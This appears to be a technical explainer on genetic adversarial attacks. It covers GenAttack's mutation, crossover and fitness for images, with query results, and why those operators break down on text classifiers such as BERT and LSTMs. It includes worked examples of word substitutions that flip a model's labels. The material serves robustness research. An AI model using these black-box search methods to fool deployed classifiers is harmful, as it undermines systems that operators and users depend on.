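# Genetic Adversarial Attacks on Text: Adapting Mutation, Crossover and Fitness from Images to Words

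## Adversarial examples, genetic algorithms and word vectors

A genetic adversarial attack is an automated search for an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong. The attacker takes an input that the model handles correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, keeps and recombines the copies that bring the model closest to a mistake, and repeats. The method suits images because every pixel can change by a tiny amount, but it has to be redesigned for sentences because words can't be changed gradually.

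The attacked models are classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed set, such as "panda" for a photograph or "positive" for a film review. A classifier usually computes a confidence score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score.

### Two adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an altered input that a model misclassifies, even though a person would still give it the original label. The model under attack is called the victim model.

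Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007 on the scale that the classifier GoogLeNet uses, which matches the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Nobody can see the difference, but the classifier's output changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

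Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If the attacker changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the score rises by ε × m × n. This can be large even when ε is small, because n may be in the hundreds of thousands. Random changes of the same size do almost nothing, because on average their effects cancel, so the attacker has to find the right directions. Goodfellow and colleagues computed them from the gradient, which measures how much the model's output responds to a small change in each pixel. A genetic algorithm doesn't use the gradient, so it has to find them by trial and error.

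*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a film review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The victim model first labelled the review negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters", after which the model labelled it positive with 59.8% confidence. In a second example, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing only "runner" with "racer" in the second sentence changed the output from "entailment" at 86% confidence to "contradiction" at 43%.

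Although readers can see that words have changed, the altered text must be valid, meaning that people still give it its original label. The change to "horrific" plainly meets this requirement. Attack software cannot check validity itself. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) explicitly states the usual assumption that the altered text has the same correct label as the original.

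A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim model outputs one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. With only two labels, as in most review data, the two goals are the same.

### What the attacker can observe

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters and can compute gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats this as the worst case, useful mainly for testing a system against the strongest possible attacker. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Each evaluation of the victim model on one input is called a query.

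Black-box attacks differ in what the model returns for each query. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence scores, while hard-label attacks, which many papers call "decision-based", get only the label. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates the difference with a picture of an airplane. If the model outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a tiny change to the picture slightly changes the scores, and the attacker learns whether it helped. But if the model outputs only "airplane", nearly every small change leaves the output the same, and the attacker learns nothing.

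A model that hides its scores still misclassifies the same inputs. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) showed in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker can fool image classifiers using only the labels they return. Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, often pure noise, and takes random steps toward the original photograph, rejecting any step that leads the model to label the image correctly. On standard image classifiers, the final alterations were about as small as those from attacks with full access to the model. Brendel and colleagues also argued that hard-label access is the realistic case, since deployed systems rarely reveal their scores.

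Queries take time and often cost money, and an unusually large number of them may attract attention. NIST identifies reducing the number of queries as the main challenge for black-box attacks.

### The genetic algorithm as a loop

A genetic algorithm is a general search method modelled loosely on natural selection. It needs no gradient or knowledge of the problem's inner structure, only a way to represent candidates and a measure of how good each one is, called its fitness. In an attack, the candidates are altered inputs, and fitness is typically the victim model's score for the wrong label. The candidates the algorithm keeps at one time are its population.

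1. Create an initial population by making random changes to copies of the original input.
2. Compute the fitness of every candidate, which costs one query each. Stop if any candidate fools the victim model.
3. Copy the fittest candidate unchanged into the next population. This is elitism.
4. Select two parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates.
5. Combine the parents into a child. This is crossover.
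6. Make a further change to the child. This is mutation.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the new population is full, then return to step 2. Give up after a fixed number of rounds, called generations.

Genetic algorithms often select parents with probability proportional to fitness. If four candidates have fitness 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their chances of selection at each draw are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The weakest candidate still becomes a parent occasionally, which helps keep the population varied.

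In uniform crossover, the child takes the value at each position from one of its two parents at random. Suppose one parent differs from the original input at positions 2 and 5 and the other at position 7. A child has a 1/8 chance of inheriting all three changes and the same chance of inheriting none. If each change slightly lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, a child with all three will usually have higher fitness than either parent, and selection will favour it in the next round. The argument for crossover is that it combines useful changes that arose in separate candidates. Specialists disagree about how much it adds to mutation and selection alone.

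Mutation introduces values that no parent has. Without it, the population soon becomes uniform, and crossing two identical parents yields the same candidate again. But mutation and crossover can also spoil a good candidate. Elitism prevents this from lowering the population's best fitness between generations.

Genetic algorithms have two weaknesses when used for attacks. First, they need many queries. A population of 50 over 20 generations takes about 1,000 just to compute fitness. Second, selection depends on differences in fitness. Under hard-label access, all candidates that have not yet fooled the model get the same score, so selection cannot rank them unless the attacker finds another measure.

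Genetic algorithms are appealing for text because there are too many possible altered texts to try them all. The search space is the set of altered texts that the allowed changes and constraints permit. Yoo and colleagues calculate that, before any constraint applies, word replacement in a text of W words with T substitutes for each gives (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts. Twenty words with four substitutes each already give about 95 trillion. A genetic algorithm is one of several ways to sample such a space, none of which guarantees finding the best text in it.

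### Word vectors and counter-fitting

To replace a word, the attacker needs other words that mean nearly the same. Many attacks find them using word vectors, also called embeddings. Each word's vector is a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have vectors near each other.

The numbers in a word's vector come from the words that occur near it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with raw counts from Wikipedia. "Information" and "digital" both occur often near "data" and "computer", while "cherry" occurs near "pie". Each word's counts form a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With three context words, "digital" and "information" have a cosine of 0.996, while "cherry" and "information" have a cosine of 0.018. Practical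 systems such as word2vec and GloVe compress this kind of evidence into 50 to 1,000 numbers per word. They give each word one fixed vector, whereas later models such as BERT compute a different vector for the same word in each context.

Words with opposite meanings also appear in similar contexts, so their vectors end up close together. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ only in the last word. This is a serious problem for an attacker. Swapping "good" for its near neighbour "bad" will change a sentiment classifier's output, but it will also change a reader's judgement, so the result is not an adversarial example.

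Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, proposed a repair that starts from finished vectors and a list of known synonyms and antonyms. Define the distance between two words as 1 minus their cosine. Counter-fitting moves the vectors so as to minimise the sum of three penalties:

- for each antonym pair, the amount by which their distance falls short of 1;
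- for each synonym pair, their distance;
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours at the start, the amount by which they have drifted apart.

The last penalty preserves what the original vectors had captured about words that appear on no list. The lists held 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe changed like this:

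| Word | Before counter-fitting | After counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The antonyms are gone from the first two rows. Mrkšić and colleagues also compared the vectors with human similarity ratings from the SimLex-999 test, where the rank correlation for GloVe rose from 0.41 to 0.58 (individual raters average 0.78 against the pooled ratings). The improved vectors are still much less reliable than a thesaurus. "Afford" is a verb and cannot replace "expensive", and "BBC" is not a synonym of "British". An attack that draws its substitutes from these vectors can make both kinds of error.

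An attacker who simply looked up nearest neighbours in a newer model's vectors would have much the same problem and would still need a repair. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that similarity measures remain misleading about synonyms and antonyms in current language models. The models do hold information that separates the two, but recovering it requires a directed probe, a small classifier fitted to the model's internal activations.

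### Filters for grammar and meaning

Attacks therefore add further checks, of which three are common. A language model estimates how probable a word is given the words around it, so an attack can use one to drop substitutes that fit the sentence badly. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and the attack can require a substitute to have the same tag as the original, which would exclude "afford". A sentence-similarity score compares the whole altered text with the original, usually by turning each into a vector, commonly with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and measuring the angle between the two vectors. An altered text is feasible if it satisfies every constraint that the attack imposes, whether or not it fools the victim model.

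All three checks are estimates by other programs. A feasible text may still read badly or mean something else.

### The recurring datasets and victim models

Most of the experiments use the same few collections of English text. IMDB holds film reviews, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, each labelled positive or negative. The reviews average 229 words, according to Alzantot and colleagues. MR, short for Movie Reviews, uses the same two labels for single sentences or short snippets. Yelp holds customers' reviews of restaurants and other businesses, also with these labels and mostly much longer than the MR texts. AG News holds short news items under four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology.

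The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is used for a different task. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the classifier must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker usually alters only the hypothesis, which averages nine words. An attack limited to changing a quarter of the words can therefore change only two in a nine-word hypothesis, compared with 25 in a hundred-word review.

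The victim models are mostly of two types, LSTMs and BERT. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a text word by word, keeping a running summary. The one that Alzantot and colleagues attacked on IMDB had 128 units and 90% accuracy. BERT, which Google released in 2018, first learns to predict hidden words in large amounts of unlabelled text, and its users then train it further on a particular task. Its base version has about 110 million parameters. Both models are small by 2026 standards, as the largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters. Results on these classifiers are therefore good for comparing attacks but weak evidence of how often a current large model would fail.

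### Measures of success

Papers report an attack's strength in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a feasible text that fools the victim model. After-attack accuracy is the victim model's accuracy on the test set once the attack has been applied. The two are easy to convert, provided that the attacker leaves alone the inputs that the model already got wrong, as Alzantot and colleagues did:

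success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

After-attack accuracies of two different models are not directly comparable as measures of the attack, because they also depend on each model's original accuracy. If a model classifies 80 of 100 test texts correctly, the other 20 need no attack. If the attack then lowers accuracy to 20%, it has succeeded on 60 of the 80 texts, a success rate of 75%. For a model that started at 95%, the same final accuracy would mean a success rate of about 79%.

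Modification rate is the share of words in the original text that the attack changed. In the "terrible" review, the attack changed five of about 40 words, a rate of roughly 12%. A lower rate is better, all else being equal, but a single badly chosen word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

A success rate also depends on what counts as feasible. Yoo and colleagues point out that looser constraints enlarge the search space, making it more likely to contain some text that fools the model. An attack can thus raise its success rate by accepting worse substitutes, without searching any better. Since the constraints are automatic estimates, only human readers can determine how many of the counted successes are valid.

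## GenAttack: the genetic attack on images

GenAttack is a score-based attack that applies the genetic loop, almost unchanged, to images. Alzantot, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) introduced it the same year as their text attack. The published version, by Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2019), appeared at GECCO, a conference on genetic and evolutionary computation.

The attack is targeted. The attacker chooses a wrong label t and a maximum distance δ, and no pixel value may differ from its original by more than δ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue. A limit of 0.05 allows a change of about 13 steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file.

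### One generation

The first population consists of N copies of the original image with random noise added. Each pixel value changes with probability ρ, by an amount drawn uniformly from the range −αδ to αδ, where α sets the step size. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, Alzantot and colleagues used N = 6, ρ = 0.05, α = 1 and δ = 0.05. About 154 of the 3,072 values in each copy therefore change, by up to 0.05 each.

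The attack then queries the victim model on each candidate x and computes its fitness:

fitness(x) = log(score of label t) − log(highest score of any other label)

If the target label has a score of 0.10 and the leading label 0.60, fitness is log(0.10/0.60), or about −1.79. It reaches 0 when the two scores are equal and is positive once the model outputs the target label. The target's score alone would also have worked as fitness, but Alzantot and colleagues found it more efficient to reward lowering the competing scores too. The logarithm helps when the target's score is tiny, as it usually is at the start for a label picked at random from a thousand. Doubling that score from 0.0001 to 0.0002 adds as much fitness as doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2.

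Since fitness is negative until the attack succeeds, the attack can't select parents with probability proportional to fitness. The released code, UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory's *GenAttack* (2018), instead uses a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive probabilities that add up to 1. A candidate with fitness F becomes a parent with probability proportional to exp(F/T), where the temperature T is a constant that controls how strongly selection favours the fittest. With the code's default of T = 0.3, a candidate with fitness −1.0 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with fitness −1.3, compared with about 20 times at T = 0.1.

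GenAttack also uses elitism. The code doesn't count a new query for the elite member because its scores are already known, so a population of six uses five queries per generation after the first.

The other five places go to children. GenAttack biases its uniform crossover so that the child tends to take more pixel values from the fitter parent. The paper's formula for the first parent's share, fitness₁ / (fitness₁ + fitness₂), is mistaken because it favours the weaker parent when fitness is negative. For parents at −1.0 and −1.3, the fitter one would supply only 43% of the values. The code uses the parents' softmax probabilities instead of raw fitness, which raises the fitter parent's share to 73%.

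Mutation then adds fresh noise to the child, with the same probability ρ and from the same range as at the start. Finally, clipping moves any value that has left its allowed range to the nearest end of that range. One pixel value might go through a generation like this:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 |
| Allowed range, with δ = 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| The two parents | 0.46 and 0.53 |
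| Child after crossover | 0.53 |
| After mutation adds 0.04 | 0.57 |
| After clipping | 0.55 |

The mutation was within the 0.05 limit, but it was added to the 0.03 that the child had inherited. Without clipping, the noise would build up over the generations until it became visible. Clipping also keeps every value between pure black and full brightness, so the result is still an image. The code clips the picture just before each query and leaves the stored noise unchanged, so this child would carry +0.07 into the next crossover even though the model received only +0.05.

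### Two devices for large images

ImageNet photographs are much harder to search, because each has 268,203 values at the 299-by-299 size that the attacked model takes. Alzantot and colleagues reduced the search space rather than enlarging the population to match. They tried several population sizes on 20 images and settled on six as a reasonable balance between the number of generations and the number of queries.

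The first version of the attack handled large images only by setting a very low mutation probability of 0.0001, which changes about 27 values per child. A revised version evolves the noise on a coarse grid of 96 by 96 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the photograph before adding it. In this bilinear enlargement, each full-size pixel gets a weighted average of the nearest values on the coarse grid. This leaves 27,648 values to search, roughly a tenth as many as before, and each one shifts a small patch of neighbouring pixels.

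The revised version also shrinks its mutations when progress stalls. Large, frequent changes help early on, when almost any direction is worth trying, but later they mostly damage a candidate that is already good. The attack therefore counts plateaus, which are runs of 100 generations without any improvement in the elite member's fitness. After k plateaus the settings are

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9^k) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9^k).

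At the start, mutation changes half the values on the coarse grid by up to 0.02 each (with δ = 0.05). After ten plateaus, it changes about 17% of them by at most 0.0075 each. In the group's tests, this schedule needed fewer queries than any fixed mutation rate they tried.

In one example from Alzantot's notes to the code, getting the model to classify a photograph of a squirrel as a "parking meter" took 74,171 queries without the two devices and 11,696 with both.

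### Results in 2018

GenAttack was mainly compared with ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the scores change. This takes two queries per value, so a full estimate for one ImageNet photograph would need over half a million. ZOO reduces this number by sampling only some of the values and using other shortcuts, but it still needs many queries.

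Alzantot and colleagues attacked correctly classified images, 1,000 from MNIST (handwritten digits), 1,000 from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, and gave each a random target label. They set δ to 0.30 for the digits and 0.05 for the photographs to match the average distortion of ZOO's successful images. The ImageNet models were Inception-v3 and a version of it hardened by adversarial training, which means its training data included adversarial examples, in this case from other models.

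| Victim model | Attack | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ZOO | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| | GenAttack | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | ZOO | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| | GenAttack | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet, standard | ZOO | 18% | 2,611,456 |
| | GenAttack without the two devices | 100% | 97,493 |
| | GenAttack | 100% | 11,081 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | ZOO | 6% | 3,584,623 |
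| | GenAttack without the two devices | 93% | 163,995 |
| | GenAttack | 95% | 21,966 |

The medians cover only successful attacks, so ZOO's figure for the standard ImageNet model comes from 18 images. Together, the two devices cut the queries on that model by a factor of almost nine. They made little difference to the success rate, which was already at or near 100%.

Most of the gap between GenAttack and ZOO reflects ZOO's inefficiency. Two other attacks from about the same time also estimated gradients, but with far fewer queries, and they came close to GenAttack on the standard ImageNet model. AutoZOOM needed a median of 13,099 queries, and a method by Ilyas and colleagues needed 14,737. GenAttack needed 15% and 25% fewer queries than these, respectively, while ZOO needed more than 200 times as many as GenAttack.

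Working without gradients was a clearer advantage against defences that process the image before classifying it. Some of these defences, such as JPEG compression, have no usable gradient. On ImageNet, GenAttack succeeded on 95% of images against a defence that reduces the number of colour levels and on 89% against JPEG compression, though for JPEG the group raised δ to 0.15. ZOO succeeded on 8% and 0%, respectively. A third defence randomly dropped half the pixels and reconstructed the picture, so the same input got different scores each time. To handle this, GenAttack averaged over 32 queries to compute each fitness value. It succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, again with δ at 0.15, and needed a median of about 188,000 queries.

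### Later image attacks

Other black-box attacks soon overtook GenAttack. In *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020) compared five attacks on the same models and images, with a cap of 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet. GenAttack had the lowest success rate in every setting but one.

Two of the strongest attacks in that comparison, Square and Parsimonious, set every pixel value to one end of its allowed range, either δ above the original or δ below it. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) explains that limiting the search to these two choices sacrifices little, because attacks mostly succeed even at the extremes. Square changes a random square block of pixels at a time and keeps the change if it helps. It has no population and no crossover, which suggests that neither is necessary for an efficient search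 on images. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that current score-based attacks can need as few as a few dozen queries. Query counts depend on the model, the limit and whether the attack is targeted, so the exact ratio to GenAttack's figures isn't very informative, but GenAttack was clearly efficient only by the standards of its time.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoCo-EA* that GenAttack's crossover, which mixes two successful parents pixel by pixel, can break up the patterns that fooled the model, so that the child fails. They changed only the crossover step of a GenAttack-style algorithm, fitting a curve between the two parents' noise and taking children from along it. On CIFAR-10 the mean number of queries fell from 12,329 to 628, and the success rate rose from 93.3% to 100%. But fitting the curve requires the model's gradients,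 which GenAttack doesn't have, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding pixel-by-pixel mixing and how much came from the extra information.

### The properties of pixels that the attack uses

For this comparison, GenAttack's assumptions matter more than its rank among image attacks. Its steps depend on five properties of pixels, most of which words lack.

- Pixel values are ordered. The value 0.53 lies between 0.50 and 0.55, so "within 0.05 of the original" has a definite meaning, and the attack can draw its noise from a range around the original value. Intermediate values are meaningful too. Kim and colleagues took pairs of successful perturbations of the same ImageNet photograph and blended them in varying proportions. Under a per-pixel limit, every blend they sampled still fooled the model.
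- Steps can be as small as the attacker likes, down to the precision of the image format. A small mutation usually shifts the scores slightly, which gives selection something to rank. The schedule that shrinks mutations also needs this property, since it assumes that a smaller change is always available.
- Each pixel value has its own limit, whatever the others are. A child made by crossover takes every value from a parent that respected the limit there, so the child is feasible too, although it may not fool the model. A limit on the total change would remove this guarantee. Suppose one parent spends the whole allowance on the left half of the picture and the other spends it on the right half. A child that inherits both halves is over the limit, though neither parent was. The GenAttack-style algorithm that Kim and colleagues tested did far worse on CIFAR-10 under a limit of this kind, succeeding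 on 6.7% of images, but that limit also allowed less change overall.
- Projection is simple. When mutation produces a forbidden image, clipping each value separately gives the nearest allowed one. This costs no queries and needs no judgement about what the picture shows, and most of the mutation survives. In the worked example, clipping kept 0.02 of the 0.04 that mutation had added.
- Neighbouring pixels can share noise. This is what makes the coarse 96-by-96 grid possible, because one number can shift a whole patch of the photograph and the result is still a photograph with faint noise. Other image attacks depend on it as well. According to Ughi and colleagues, the developers of ZOO had already shown that treating pixels in clusters saves queries, and Square's blocks are clusters of the same kind.

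## Why the image operators fail on words

Fitness, selection and elitism work unchanged on sentences because they use only the victim model's output scores, which a text classifier also provides. But GenAttack alters images by adding noise to pixel values, clipping the result and mixing the values of two parents, and all three steps fail on sentences.

### Adding noise to a word

A computer stores a word as its number in a vocabulary list. An attacker could add noise to that number, but words with nearby numbers need not have similar meanings. In an alphabetical list, "dull" comes just before "dumb" and a long way after its synonym "boring". In a list ordered by frequency, the word after "dull" is similar to it only in how often people use it.

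The distance between word vectors reflects similarity, but adding noise to a vector usually produces a point that matches no word. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) gives this as the reason gradient-based image attacks do not apply directly to text. The usual workaround is to round the result to the nearest word.

Rounding a shifted word vector to the nearest word either returns the original word or replaces it with another. If the nearest other word lies at distance d, any shift shorter than d/2 returns the original, so the text and its score stay the same and selection has no basis for ranking the candidates. A longer shift may replace the word entirely. Noise therefore can't change "dull" as slightly as it can change a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.51.

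Random noise is especially poor at this because word vectors have so many dimensions. In 300 dimensions, a random shift of length r typically moves the vector only about r/17 toward any given neighbour (17 ≈ √300). The vector rounds to that neighbour only if the shift covers half the distance to it, so even a shift of length d will almost never change the word. The attacker needs noise several times longer than d, and the vector may well then round to a word much farther away than the nearest neighbour.

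The nearest neighbour may also be an antonym, as "west" is for "east" before counter-fitting. Counter-fitting moves such pairs apart but does not remove the gaps between words.

An attacker with gradients can at least choose the direction of the shift. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) describes how Papernot and colleagues did this in 2016. They picked words at random, shifted their vectors according to the gradient and replaced each word with the one nearest its shifted vector. Alzantot and colleagues judged the resulting texts incoherent, because the method took no account of meaning or syntax. *SemAttack* (2022) improved the approach by penalising large shifts and choosing replacements only from a prepared list of similar words, so that most words stay the same and a few change to a close neighbour. However, it is a white-box method and relies heavily on the list to preserve meaning.

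A black-box attacker can mutate a text without using the vectors at this step, by replacing a word with one drawn from its substitution set. The replacement is always a real word, but the changes are coarse, and often a word has no substitutes. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used counter-fitted vectors to find at most eight neighbours per word within a distance limit. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 24,389 had no neighbours.

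Jia and colleagues also followed chains from a word to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on, and found a single connected group of 19,122 words that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". An attack that keeps replacing its own replacements can therefore turn praise into condemnation through steps that each look harmless. GenAttack avoids this drift on images because it always measures the allowed change from the original image.

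Two other parts of GenAttack's mutation have no counterpart in text either. The schedule that shrinks the noise when progress stalls can't make a change smaller than one word, and one word can already be a large step. Replacing "runner" with "racer" turned an entailment into a contradiction. The coarse grid fails because neighbouring words can't share a change the way neighbouring pixels share a shift in brightness.

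### Visible changes and the missing clipping rule

Readers can see every changed word. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, consider an imperceptible change to text almost impossible. A text attack therefore loses the main advantage of an image attack, which can combine tiny changes to thousands of values. The closest equivalent would be to replace every word of a review with its nearest neighbour, but Alzantot and colleagues point out that the result would look odd to any reader. A text attack has to work by changing only a few words, so it usually caps their number. Alzantot and colleagues set the cap at 20% of the words for film reviews and 25% for the SNLI hypotheses.

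Changing even one word may invalidate an attack. In an example from Zang and colleagues, replacing "she" with "he" changes the output of a model that identifies a person's gender, but it also changes the correct answer.

Clipping can't repair grammar or meaning. It keeps each pixel value within the attack's limit, but grammar sets no such range for each word. In "the actors was dull", neither "actors" nor "was" is wrong by itself. An editor could change either one, and adjusting their vectors wouldn't show which to change. Meaning is even harder to repair than grammar. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) lists two obstacles to using image methods on text: words are discrete, and the constraint that an altered text must satisfy is difficult to define.

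The automatic filters can reject a bad text, but they don't produce the nearest acceptable one. Restoring original words until the text passes is the only repair that always works. Each restoration completely undoes a change, whereas clipping a pixel usually keeps part of the mutation.

### The size of the search space

If each of W words can be kept or replaced with one of T substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 possible altered texts, excluding the original. For 20 words with eight substitutes each, that is 9^20 − 1, or about 1.2 × 10^19. Trying them all at a million queries per second would take about 385,000 years.

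The size of the search space alone doesn't explain why text is harder. With a perturbation limit of 0.05, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take about 25 levels, which gives more than 10^4,000 possible pictures. GenAttack typically needed only about 800 queries in that space, because small changes in the scores could guide selection. Word substitution provides much less of this guidance.

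A cap on changes shrinks the search space. If at most four of the 20 words may change, the number of versions is the sum of C(20, k) × 8^k for k from 1 to 4, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of 20. This comes to about 20 million. Longer texts still have too many versions to search exhaustively. A 100-word review with a cap of 20 changes, for example, has about 6 × 10^38. Crossover can also break the cap, because two texts within it can produce a child that exceeds it.

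### When a child of two feasible parents is feasible

If each position has its own fixed list of allowed words, uniform crossover of two allowed texts always produces another allowed text, just as it does for images when each pixel value has its own limit. Jia and colleagues define allowed texts this way. For each position i of the original text x, they fix a set S(x, i) that includes the original word, and a text is allowed if its word at every position i belongs to S(x, i).

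Moraglio and Sudholt (2015), in *Principled Design and Runtime Analysis of Abstract Convex Evolutionary Search*, give a general geometric theory of when crossover preserves feasibility, and it applies to text. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Uniform crossover always produces a child on the "segment" between its parents, meaning that the child's distances to the two parents add up to the distance between them. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its members, so if both parents are in a convex set, their child is too.

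Moraglio and Sudholt explain that for binary strings, the convex sets are exactly the schemata. A schema is a template, such as \*\*01, that lists the allowed values for each position, so each position is either fixed or free.

For words too, if crossover never produces an infeasible child, the feasible texts are all the combinations of one list of words per position. To show this, we list every word that appears at each position in some feasible text, then pick any one word from each list. We start with a feasible text that has the first chosen word in its position, cross it with a feasible text that has the second, taking only that word, and continue to the last position. Every child along the way is feasible, so the final text, which has all the chosen words, is feasible too.

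Therefore, only constraints that can be written as one fixed list of allowed words per position guarantee that crossing two feasible parents gives a feasible child. Under any other constraint, at least one pair of feasible parents can produce an infeasible child.

### Grammar, idiom and similarity

Agreement between a noun and its verb is a constraint of this kind:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The staff seemed rude. |
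| Parent 1 | The employees seemed rude. |
| Parent 2 | The staff appears rude. |
| Child | The employees appears rude. |

Each parent is grammatical and differs from the original by one word, a noun in one parent and a verb in the other. A child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both changes, in which case the noun and verb no longer agree. A filter that only checks that nouns replace nouns and verbs replace verbs would accept this child.

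Fixed lists still allow the error. If "employees" is on the list for the second word and "appears" is on the list for the third, a child containing "employees appears" is feasible by definition but ungrammatical. An attacker can add an agreement check, but then choosing each word from its position's list is no longer enough to make a text feasible, so crossover can't guarantee a feasible child. The attacker can instead prune the lists until no combination can clash, but here that means removing either "employees" or "appears", which leaves fewer texts to search.

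Crossover can break idioms in a similar way. Suppose the original text praises "first class" acting, one parent has "top notch", and the other has "first rate". A child could have "first notch", which isn't an English expression.

Sentence similarity depends on all the words together. Suppose an attack requires a similarity score of at least 0.90, and two parents with different changes score 0.93 and 0.92. If the drops in similarity roughly add up, a child with all the changes scores about 0.85 and falls below the threshold.

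*Notes on information geometry and evolutionary processes* describes how crossover leaves the frequency of each value at each position unchanged, on average, but weakens the dependencies between positions. In a large population where half the texts contain "the employee appears" and half "the employees appear", one round of uniform crossover between random parents gives a quarter of the children a noun and verb that don't match. With no selection or mutation, that share rises to 37.5% after a second round and approaches one half with further rounds, while the four noun and verb forms stay as common as they were at the start.

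### The cap on changes

Take a 20-word text with a cap of 20%, so that at most four words may change. Two parents have each changed three words, and none of the six changed positions overlap. A child inherits each of the six changes with probability one half, which gives 2^6 = 64 equally likely combinations:

| Changes inherited | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children out of 64 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |

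Seven children in 64, or 11%, have five or six changes and exceed the cap, although both parents were under it.

Mutation after crossover makes this worse. If it always changes a word that is still unchanged in the child, the 15 children with exactly four changes also exceed the cap, and the share rises to 22 in 64, or 34%. The risk also grows as the search brings parents closer to the cap. When each parent has four changed words, again without overlap, 36% of their children exceed the cap before any mutation. The risk is lower when the parents have the same words changed, as most will in a converged population.

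In the geometric theory, the texts that respect the cap form a ball, the set of all points within a given distance of a centre. Here the centre is the original text and the distance is four words. Balls in ordinary space are convex, but Moraglio (2011) warns in *Abstract Convex Evolutionary Search* that this isn't true for every measure of distance. His example is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. The seven bad children show that it isn't true for the Hamming distance either.

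### Repairing or rejecting the child

Crossover can still work when a constraint ties several values together, provided the values are continuous. Michalewicz, Logan and Swaminathan, in *Evolutionary Operators for Continuous Convex Parameter Spaces*, repair an infeasible child by undoing part of the exchange. In one of their examples, two numbers must satisfy x₁² ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ + 4, with x₁ between −3 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 8. The points (2, 5) and (−1, 2) are both allowed, but swapping their second numbers gives (2, 2) and (−1, 5), which are not. Moving each second number only a third of the way toward the other gives (2, 4) and (−1, 3), which are allowed. Because the region is convex in the ordinary sense, reducing the exchange far enough always works. This repair doesn't work for words, because there is no word a third of the way from "seemed" to "appears".

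The cap on changes is easier to repair than grammar because a program can count them. *Balanced Crossover Operators in Genetic Algorithms* (Manzoni, Mariot and Tuba, 2019) studies a stricter problem, where every string of zeros and ones must contain a fixed number of ones. Ordinary crossover usually breaks this rule. One remedy is to lower the fitness of strings that break it, but the algorithm then wastes many evaluations on strings it can't use. The other is to count the ones and zeros while building the child. Crossover takes each bit from a random parent until the child has its full number of ones or zeros, then fills the remaining places with the other value.

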